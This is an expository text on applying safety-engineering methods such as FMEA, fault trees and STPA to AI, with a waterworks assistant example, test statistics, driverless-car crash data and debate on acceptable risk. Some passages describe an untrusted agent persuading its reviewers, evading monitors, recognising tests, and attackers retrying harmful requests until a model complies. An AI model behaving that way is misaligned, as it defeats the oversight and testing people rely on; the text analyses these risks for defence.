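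Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers choose one event they want to prevent and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They join the failures with AND gates, where everything below must fail, and OR gates, where one failure is enough. Suppose the event is undisinfected water leaving the plant. The plant has a main chlorine pump, a standby pump, a chlorine tank, and a valve that closes the outlet when the chlorine level drops. In a given month the main pump fails with probability 0.02, the standby pump fails to take over with probability 0.05, and the tank runs dry with probability 0.001. The valve sticks on 1 in 100 of the occasions when it has to close. If these failures are independent, the probability of the event is approximately

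$$(0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.001) \times 0.01 = 0.00002,$$

or once in about 4,000 years. The engineers also learn which combinations matter. Here the valve has to stick in every one of them, so they would probably start with the valve.

Both methods suit parts that wear out at rates people have measured. Khlaaf argues that software fails because of mistakes in its design, whereas a diaphragm splits at random. A program with such a mistake will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. Her example is a program in which two processes wrongly use the same stored value at once. Only a change to the design would remove the fault, because a fresh copy of the program would contain it too. Counting failures does little to help engineers find the mistake. Because both methods concentrate on parts, engineers can also overlook harm that arises when parts that each work properly interact.

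Software engineers use stricter development methods, including mathematical proof and comprehensive testing, as the required safety integrity level rises, instead of measuring a failure rate. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods do not carry over to a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written design. Even the first step of an FMEA, dividing the system into parts, is difficult. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions are spread throughout it, so there are no boundaries at which to divide it.

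The older methods are still useful in a system that includes an AI model. The pumps and the valve can fail in the same ways as before, whoever drafts the maintenance orders. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for component defects, as one part of a wider assessment. Some of Rismani and colleagues' interviewees suggested applying FMEA to the stages of building a model, such as data collection, labelling and training. An engineer could also add a branch for "bad maintenance order" to the fault tree, but she would first have to think of it and then find a probability for it, and the tree is little help with either.

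### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. An accident happens when nothing keeps the system within its safety constraints, whether or not a part has broken. The standard guide, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), divides the analysis into four steps.

First, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent, and the analysts identify the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system, so "the operator is distracted" is only a possible cause of one. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". The handbook recommends no more than about ten hazards and bans the word "unsafe" from their descriptions, since the analysts are supposed to work out what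 is unsafe.

Second, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows every controller (a person, a team or a program), the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. Each controller also has a process model, which is its beliefs about what it controls. An arrow from one box to another means that the first can send the second a command, though the second may not obey it.

Third, the analysts ask when each control action could lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller does not take the action, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Each answer must include the circumstances, because an action that is normally safe can be dangerous in some situations. Automatic braking, for example, is dangerous while an aircraft is taking off.

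Fourth, they work out why a controller might behave in that way, or why others might fail to carry out a correct command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes analysts can find at this stage. The result is a set of safety requirements, each traceable to a loss.

The analysts assign no probabilities. They are also not allowed to dismiss a dangerous action because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard will not work.

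### A maintenance assistant at a waterworks

The waterworks might buy an assistant built on a language model. The assistant would read the maintenance database and the equipment manuals, then draft orders for technicians, specifying which equipment to take out of service, when, and for how long. A supervisor would approve each draft before anyone acted on it.

The managers, the staff and the town agree on three losses:

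- L-1: people become ill or die from drinking the water.
- L-2: a worker is injured or killed.
- L-3: the town loses its water supply.

The analysts identify three hazards that could lead to them:

- H-1: the plant sends out water without enough disinfectant (L-1).
- H-2: workers are inside or touching equipment that is running, filling or under pressure (L-2).
- H-3: the plant sends out less water than the town needs (L-3).

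The constraint for H-1 is that all water leaving the plant must contain enough disinfectant. If it does not, the plant must detect this and stop the water from reaching customers.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the rules for approving orders; choose what the assistant can read | Incident reports; lists of overdue work |
| Supervisor | Approves, changes or rejects drafts | The draft; the maintenance database |
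| Assistant | Drafts orders | The maintenance database; manuals |
| Technicians | Isolate, repair and restart equipment | The approved order; what they see on site |
| Control-room operators | Start, stop and adjust the treatment process | Live readings of pumps, flow and chlorine |

The handbook notes that drawing the structure sometimes makes a flaw obvious, and it does here. The operators know which pumps are running, but that information does not reach the assistant or the supervisor.

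Next the analysts consider the assistant's one control action, which is drafting an order. The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time. It applies here because an order keeps equipment out of service for a stated period.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant drafts no order to recalibrate the chlorine sensor when recalibration is overdue | H-1 |
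| Provided | It drafts an order to remove the standby chlorine pump while the main pump is out for repair | H-1, H-3 |
| Wrong time or order | It drafts an order to refill a filter tank before the technicians inside have reported finishing | H-2 |
| Too long or too short | Its order switches off the automatic outlet valve for a day, for work on the sensor that takes an hour | H-1 |

The analysts then ask why, for example, the assistant would order the removal of the standby pump while the main pump is out of service. Suppose the main pump breaks down at two in the morning. Technicians take it away and telephone the control room, but nobody will enter the job in the database until the day shift arrives. At seven the assistant finds that the standby pump is due for its quarterly service, and the database still lists both pumps as available. It drafts a clear, well-reasoned order. The supervisor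 checks the order against the same database and approves it, and a technician removes the pump.

Chlorine dosing stops. If the outlet valve is working, it closes, and the town soon runs short of water. If an earlier order has switched the valve off, undisinfected water reaches customers. The assistant reasoned correctly from its records, and the supervisor followed the procedure. In the terms Dobbe takes from Leveson, the assistant lacked observability, because it could not find out the state of the equipment it was giving orders about. The earlier fault tree's figure of 4,000 years is also too optimistic, because it assumed that the standby pump would be out of action only by chance.

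From this scenario the analysts can write requirements:

1. An interlock must keep technicians from isolating one chlorine pump while the other is stopped, unless the outlet is already closed.
2. The assistant must read the live state of the pumps and must not draft an order to isolate one if the reading is missing or out of date.
3. The approval screen must show the supervisor the live state before it shows the assistant's explanation.
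4. The outlet valve must switch itself back on when the time needed for the work has passed.
5. The managers must repeat the analysis whenever the supplier changes the model.

Only the second requirement concerns how the assistant behaves. The interlock would prevent this accident even if the draft were wrong and the supervisor tired. The exception for a closed outlet exists because technicians may have to isolate both pumps if both are leaking chlorine. It protects the workers and the drinkers but allows H-3 to occur, and STPA does not determine how many hours without water the town should accept for that protection.

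An experienced plant engineer might have foreseen all this without STPA, but the method has the advantage of making her examine every control action, including the routine ones. According to the handbook, the four types are "provably complete", but that applies only to the ways a given action can go wrong. If the analysts leave the night shift's telephone call out of their description of the system, they can fill in every cell of the table and still miss the scenario.

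### What practitioners made of the methods

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten minutes. She alternated which method came first so that the order would not favour either.

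The interviewees had no agreed definition of the risks their job was to assess, and they welcomed the structure that FMEA and STPA offered. Many already knew something like FMEA, but they noticed that it did not systematically account for the people who use a system. They liked that STPA starts with people and what they could lose. Some doubted that arrows for control and feedback could represent social life accurately, and one scientist said it was very difficult to get anyone to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system.

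They were less hopeful that their employers would adopt either method. One product manager said that such processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Companies reward product teams for launching products, and the people who assess risks often cannot make those teams act on what they find.

These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, and none of them carried out an analysis. The study is better evidence about the obstacles inside companies than about whether the methods find hazards. Rismani and colleagues also warn that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. An analysis might slightly improve the safety of software that guesses people's gender, but it would not address the objection that guessing gender should not be automated at all.

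Rismani and two colleagues then adapted STPA for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents their guideline, PHASE, which allows for systems whose inner workings people cannot see and whose capabilities are uncertain. The researchers found that the analysis could reveal sources of harm in an AI system's development as well as its operation.

### STPA inside the AI companies

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the published safety frameworks of frontier AI developers mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He argues that without one, a company cannot be very confident that it has found every important hazard.

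Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of how a company might safely use an untrusted AI agent for its own research. He found several ways this arrangement could fail. An unchecked function might not work as its designers assumed. The agent might be able to persuade a human reviewer. The staff responsible for stopping the agent might see a problem but delay because the research was urgent and they lacked the authority to insist. Testing the model alone would not reveal this last problem.

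He does not claim that only STPA could find these causes. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test, and he did not compare his results with those of a team that brainstormed for the same number of hours. On the effort required, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the pilot was about keeping online services running, not frontier AI.

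Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent at an imaginary AI company that they constructed from public documents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against fault trees because control might be lost gradually, without any event to put at the top of the tree, and against FMEA because it examines parts one at a time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives a similar reason for using STPA on this problem: a loss can occur while every component is working properly.

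Carlucci and colleagues used three methods. With the first, a relative of STPA for systems at an early stage of design, they found gaps in the companies' published frameworks. From the public record, they could identify someone who can expand an agent's deployment, but nobody responsible for cutting it back, assessing catastrophic risk or reporting incidents. They acknowledge that such people may well exist inside the companies, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

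They used STPA to identify six losses and eight hazards. In one scenario, the alarm, the safety team and the off switch all work, but the team orders the shutdown after the agent has already done harm, because the decision had to go through a slow procedure or the warning sat in a queue.

The third method comes from Hollnagel, who prefers to study how work normally goes right. Analysts using it look for harm that builds up from ordinary variation while every control works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

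- Staff grant exceptions, delete alarms that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same hours, so all the safeguards weaken together.
- The company installs a more capable model overnight, but its monitoring is still set for the old one.
- The agent's code and tests accumulate until reviewers are judging its new work by standards it helped to write.
- The agent's explanation arrives together with its code, and reviewers end up checking the explanation.

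The supervisor at the waterworks would be vulnerable to the last of these, so the approval screen should show the pumps first. Dobbe describes a loop like the third in predictive policing. Officers make more arrests in districts they already over-police, and developers train the next model on those arrests, so correcting the first model's statistics does not break the loop.

Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts might draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They had no operating data, so they could not say whether any of the patterns is happening, and they decline to rank their findings by importance. Hollnagel's method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, which would be false of an agent trying to evade its monitors. Their list is best read as questions that an AI company, unlike outsiders, could answer from its own records.

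They also used language models to propose and group loss scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Mylius thinks that dividing the analysis into small, traceable tasks will make it easier to hand some of the work to AI. Any AI tool that does this work would need its own hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and finds hazards such as unlogged model answers and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

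### A model with no fixed use

Mylius, like Carlucci and colleagues, chose an agent that works inside the company that built it. Such a company knows who uses the agent, what it can reach and who can switch it off, so an analyst can draw the diagram. Neither study shows that STPA works for a model released to the public. Several of Rismani and colleagues' interviewees wondered how either method would work for a system with no defined application, or with many.

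The second and third steps are difficult for a general-purpose model. An analyst can list the losses, but she cannot draw the control structure, because it differs between a waterworks, a school and a law firm. Without it, she does not know the circumstances in which an action would be taken, so she cannot judge whether the action is dangerous. For example, she cannot consider whether an order is dangerous while the main pump is out for repair unless she knows that there is a pump.

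Khlaaf proposes assessing an AI model for stated conditions of use rather than for every possible use. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain from driverless cars, where it means the stated conditions under which a car is designed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. A car that is safe in those conditions may not be safe in a city or in snow.

For AI, she describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the points where data or commands enter and leave the system, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. The assessors fix the application first. They then go through the other headings, including those that seem irrelevant, and record the hazards that arise from combinations of them. They score each hazard for severity and likelihood, then score it again after each round of safeguards until they find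 the remaining risk acceptable.

One of her sample entries concerns software that classifies skin cancers. Its training images do not properly represent some groups of patients, so the software may tell a patient with darker skin that a cancer is harmless. Another concerns a driverless car in which a faulty calculation produces an error value instead of a speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. A third concerns a worker who labels hateful text and suffers lasting distress, a harm that a test of the finished model's accuracy would not detect.

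Limiting the analysis to one application greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider. Her 8 kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics make 152 pairs for a single application. All 17 of her application areas would make 2,584 combinations, before anyone had looked at data or assets. Assessors could dismiss many of the pairs quickly, but only if they knew the application well.

This works for the waterworks. The assistant's domain might be routine maintenance of listed equipment in one plant, with live data and a supervisor on duty. The managers could forbid the assistant to draft emergency repairs and block any order for unlisted equipment. Khlaaf offers no way to estimate the likelihoods, which leaves a large gap.

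The proposal mostly moves the work from the developer of the underlying model to users such as the waterworks, which knows its pumps but not how the model was trained or when the supplier will change it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies along such a supply chain have no standard way to list what they depend on or who is responsible for what. A developer could state a domain in its terms of use but would have trouble enforcing it. Unlike a car, whose sensors can detect snow, a chatbot usually cannot tell whether someone asking about chlorine runs a waterworks or has a swimming pool.

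An operational design domain also does little about people who mean harm, since a criminal will not keep to the approved uses. Khlaaf does, however, ask assessors to consider attacks on the system and its assets. Under her proposal, a model released for any use is unassessed except for the applications that somebody has analysed. This is accurate, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

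### Threat models and capability tests

Developers make that decision mostly with threat models and capability tests. A threat model in this sense describes how a severe harm could happen. For example, criminals with little expertise might use an AI model to break into a waterworks' control system. The developer works out which step they would need help with, perhaps finding a flaw in the control software, and tests the AI model on tasks that require the same skill. If it performs above a threshold chosen in advance, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or delays the release.

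The developer works backwards from a few terrible outcomes, much as an engineer does with a fault tree. This has an advantage over starting with a list of uses, because a model that cannot perform an essential step cannot supply that step to anyone, whatever they had planned. Mylius accepts that a company that already knows which hazards worry it most should concentrate on preventing those before trying to cover everything.

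However, the argument depends on the quality of the test. Ziosi and colleagues report that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will have, and that small changes in a task's wording can alter the result. The argument also weakens as models improve and fail fewer tests.

Even a sound test measures a hazard, not the risk. The risk also depends on how many criminals want to attack waterworks and whether the control systems are connected to the internet. Ziosi and colleagues therefore call capability a proxy for risk, and a poor one for harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

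Khlaaf has a related complaint about developers' use of "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful output. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. Developers who only look for harmful output are doing something closer to stress testing, which assesses the model but not the people who would have to deal with an attack.

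None of these methods would detect what went wrong that morning at the waterworks. No threat model would include it, because nobody meant any harm and the AI had no dangerous skill. The assistant would probably have scored well on a test of drafting maintenance orders, since its draft was correct according to the records.

Some researchers are looking for a method between the two. Ziosi and colleagues describe one in which analysts list aspects of a model, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its setting allows it to do, instead of its uses. They then trace how these aspects could lead to harm. A developer could start such a list before knowing who the customers are. These lists can look more complete than they are, and records of past incidents are a weak check on them because reported incidents tend to be those that attract publicity.

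Mylius suggests using the two approaches together. An STPA team can use threat models to choose which losses to start with, and the team's scenarios can show which capabilities are worth testing. At the waterworks, for example, the second requirement calls for testing whether the assistant declines to draft an order when the pump reading is ten minutes old. General benchmarks are unlikely to include this test. The waterworks can run it itself, but would have to repeat it after every change to the model, so it needs the supplier to announce each change in advance.

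## How much risk is acceptable, and can it be measured?

Suppose the waterworks runs that test 300 times, with a different pump and a different out-of-date reading each time, and the assistant always declines to draft the order. The results give the managers an upper limit on the failure rate, which they can compare with the rate they are prepared to tolerate. The managers still can't conclude that the assistant will never fail in service, because one that failed once in 1,000 times would probably pass all 300 tests. AI developers seldom have enough evidence to put a useful limit on the rate of a rare failure, and there is no general agreement on how much risk is tolerable.

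### What a clean record proves

If the assistant fails with probability $p$ on each test, it passes one test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The managers want the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By convention, that is the value at which a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

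$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an AI assistant passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. An assistant with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The true rate may be far lower. If the assistant had failed once, the limit would rise to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%.

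The same rule gives the number of clean trials that a target requires, which is about 3 divided by the target rate.

| Target | Clean record needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor's shutdown system: 1 failure in 2,000 demands | 6,000 demands | A long but feasible series of tests |
| A driverless car: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | About 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour |
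| An aircraft: 1 critical failure per billion flight-hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one aircraft |

Ziosi and colleagues report that the aircraft figure is the American limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the figure for cars in 2016, using the US death rate for human drivers as the target. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), that rate has stayed at around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the top of that range, the distance falls to about 214 million miles.

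Even good cars would struggle to pass a test that required 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three fatal crashes over that distance, so they would have only a 1-in-20 chance of passing. Cars twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

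Aircraft engineers avoid 340,000 years of testing by measuring how often individual parts fail and multiplying the probabilities. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to check each channel. The engineers rely on strict development methods for the software. Neither approach is easy to apply to a language model. Two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake on the same input, and two models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

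### Updates, attackers and test recognition

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same and the tests resemble the conditions of use. The waterworks staff could break the first condition without noticing. If they wrote 30 scenarios and made ten versions of each by changing the names and numbers, all ten versions might pass or fail together. They would then have 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10% instead of 1%.

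Frequent updates break the second condition. Suppose the assistant drafts 20 orders a day. After three months and 1,800 orders without a dangerous draft, the limit is 1 in 600. If the supplier then replaces the model, the managers must either start counting again or find a reason to believe the new version is no worse. They can rerun the old tests, but those will mainly catch mistakes that are already known.

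The third condition fails when somebody attacks the system. A tester who sends 1,000 typical harmful requests and gets 1,000 refusals can put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for similar requests. An attacker can send other kinds of requests and keep trying. Even if each attempt had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They could then reuse or publish the request that worked.

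A model that can recognise a test, as those in Großmann's example may have done, violates the third condition, and more testing cannot fix this. If the model behaves well because it has detected a test, a million clean results put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but provide very little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that people notice failures. A crash is hard to miss, but if a supervisor approved a bad maintenance order that happened to cause no trouble, managers would count the order as a success.

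Developers can avoid some of these problems by sampling real use, which includes the requests people actually make and gives a model fewer clues that anyone is assessing it. But they can collect this evidence only while the public is exposed to the system. That is tolerable when a failure means a misplaced comma, and much less so when it means a stopped chlorine pump. Failures that would cause human extinction cannot be measured this way, because nobody would survive the first one.

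### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis come closer to meeting these conditions than most AI systems. They do one job, American regulators require their operators to report crashes, and human drivers on similar streets provide a comparison. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's distance.

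The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows are approximations calculated from the company's published rates and reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
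| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Three crashes is a small count, but luck cannot plausibly explain the difference in the first row. The 95% confidence interval extends to about nine crashes, which would still be about 85% below the human figure. All these counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

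The record proves much less about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed three or four people over this distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would fall just short of passing Kalra and Paddock's test. Serious injuries are common enough to measure at this scale, and a 95% fall in serious and fatal crashes combined makes it likely that deaths have fallen too.

Waymo adjusts the human crash figures before comparing them with its own. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for "any injury" to account for them. It makes no such allowance for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. It also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the cars keep to urban roads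 Waymo has mapped in advance, and that critics want more independent studies because much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners.

Other kinds of evidence agree with Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars in four cities, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among drivers in general. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo collaborated on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in reports from every company required to file them, a method that needs no mileage figures. The mix is consistent with Waymo's own studies, which found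 large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but it cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

Even here, the conditions hold only roughly. Waymo has expanded into new areas and changed its software over the years, so the 271 million miles were driven by several versions of the system in a changing set of places. They are weak evidence of how safely it would drive on a snowy mountain road.

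The evidence also arrived after the cars had begun to carry passengers. Waymo calls the comparison a "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. Kalra and Paddock's distance was out of reach for a company with 100 test cars, but Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would cover the distance in about 16 months. Waymo could reach that scale only by offering a service to the public, so somebody had to decide that the cars were safe enough before these figures existed.

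### Safer than a human driver

The usual standard for that decision is that the car should be at least as safe as a human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this "positive risk balance" and explains why it is hard to quantify. The comparison could cover deaths alone or injuries as well. A national average is a poor benchmark for a car that drives in only one city. Regulators could also compare the car with sober drivers, which would be a stricter standard. If drunk drivers caused 30% of deaths and drove very few of the miles, the death rate for sober drivers would be nearly 30% lower than the average.

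The standard is appealing because people will travel anyway, and a regulator who waits for perfection leaves them with human drivers, the more dangerous option. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than Waymo's cars over the same distance. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art.

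Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think it is not enough to lower the total, which they call "net risk". They object that good results in one place can then be used to excuse bad ones in another. Their first worry is that risk may move from one group to another. For example, a taxi fleet might cut a city's traffic deaths from 100 to 60 a year while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. The total would fall by 40%, but pedestrians, who may never use the taxis, would be 50% more likely to be killed.

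Their second objection concerns negligence. A motorist who runs into the back of a bus is liable for it, however many miles she has driven safely, and Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran into the back of a San Francisco bus. A fleet might also have a low death rate but regularly pass stopped school buses. Parents would not accept the low death rate as a justification, and regulators normally order a manufacturer to fix a dangerous defect without first checking whether its cars are safer than average. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore proposes wider definitions of safety, in which an acceptable total risk is only one of the constraints a vehicle must satisfy.

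Waymo's record largely answers the first objection, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen by even more than injuries overall. It doesn't answer the second, because a table that ignores fault cannot show whether the three serious crashes involved careless driving by the car. The comparison with human drivers is still useful, though it works better as a minimum than as a sufficient test. A fleet that injured more people than human drivers do would be very hard to justify.

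*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) rejects average human performance as a threshold. The paper, which is mainly about military AI, argues that AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict and differ from human failures. An average error rate can hide that difference. Two radiologists who each miss 5% of tumours will probably miss different ones, so a second reading helps, but a thousand hospitals with the same software may all miss the same tumours. The argument is strongest where there is no record of human performance to compare with, as is the case for officers who choose targets from a computer's list.

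Developers of general-purpose AI also use comparisons. They often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues find no agreement on the baseline. Some developers compare a model with human performance, some with the world at an earlier date, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparisons with other models are the most worrying, because small increases in risk add up. If every new model were 10% riskier than the one before it, each increase could seem minor, but after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times the original.

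### Thresholds for frontier models

Most large developers base their thresholds on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set such capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The best argument for this approach is that a company can test a model's abilities before release, whereas it cannot count disasters that have not happened. The difficulty is getting from an ability to a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals a year try to break into the control systems of waterworks and 1 in 10,000 succeeds. That is one successful attack in ten years. A new AI model would raise their chances to 1 in 2,000, or one attack every two years. Safeguards that blocked nine-tenths of the extra help would bring the rate back down to

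$$0.1 + \frac{0.5 - 0.1}{10} = 0.14 \text{ attacks a year},$$

or about one every seven years. The capability test helps with only one of these inputs, the improvement in the criminals' chances. Somebody else has to estimate how many criminals will try and how well the safeguards will work. After all that, society still has to decide whether the benefits of the model justify one extra attack every 25 years. Some researchers want companies to do this kind of calculation and to state their limits as amounts of harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe several such proposals, which use numerical tiers and models of particular scenarios.

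*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' published safety policies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored close to zero for committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. When a company revised its policy without explaining the changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had made a sensible adjustment or weakened its commitment.

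Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define criteria for accepting each of the most serious risks. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a margin for error, and go ahead only if it decides that the risk is acceptable.

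This improves on a promise to avoid "severe" harm because an outsider can ask which tier a model has reached and why the company drew the line there. But the code prescribes only the form of the criteria, and each company decides what level of risk to accept. Two companies could follow the code faithfully and accept quite different chances of the same disaster. METR (2025) published a template for companies that draws mainly on the code and includes a section on risk tiers. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

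The 2022 forum post that follows Yudkowsky does set a numerical threshold, a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. With a world population of about 8 billion, an AGI exactly at that limit would give the average person at least a 1 in 16 risk of death, over 600 times the yearly limit that HSE sets for the public. The post treats the figure as a milestone that developers could soon improve on, not as a level of risk it recommends accepting. Like ordinary engineering, it also rejects the idea that safety outweighs every benefit.

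The 50% limit has the same weakness as the companies' words: nobody can measure whether a deployment meets it. A developer could not run 300 trial deployments, and the post expects no proof either way. Somebody would have to judge the risk, and a developer eager to deploy might judge a 60% risk to be 40%. A limit of one in a million would be just as hard to check, though it would at least put the burden on those who wanted to go ahead.

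### Who should set the level?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies should not be choosing these levels. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk but not decide whether to accept it. He considered it a mark of autocracy when they did both. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the same as HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

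Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. The first treats a year of disability for one person as worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people, because the burden grows heavier the longer one person bears it. The second counts only the total, so the two are equal. He observed that democracies use a mixture, while autocracies and armies lean towards the total. The choice of method matters for Koopman and Widen's pedestrians, and collecting more data can't settle it.

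Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have failed to agree on a tolerable level of risk for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap. In their view, these groups use a supposed arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify putting AI into military and other critical systems faster, and with weaker safeguards, than engineers would normally accept. They find this especially perverse because Starr's generation worked out strict limits for nuclear power during an actual arms race.

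The low scores for the companies' policies support the first part of this criticism, but governments share the responsibility. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies volunteered to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and the governments there welcomed the promise, Computer Weekly reports. The second part of the criticism treats two arguments as one. Someone who wants to beat China may well accept more risk to move faster, but fear of extinction usually leads people, Yudkowsky among them, to demand lower limits and slower development.

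Who has the authority to adopt a risk limit also matters more than who first proposes it. HSE's experts proposed the British limits, but they published their reasoning, and one of the limits rests on a judgement about Canvey Island made by ministers answerable to Parliament. AI companies could similarly estimate risks and propose acceptable levels, provided that others could check the estimates and reject the proposals.

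A committee of British MPs reached much the same view in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements, and the first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry.

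Several other gaps concern the evidence such decisions would need. The government has no legal power to obtain a model before release, no independent body has to verify a company's safety claims, and companies need not report serious incidents. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models. If it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act on its assessment. In September the committee had asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic whether companies should decide for themselves which of their models are powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

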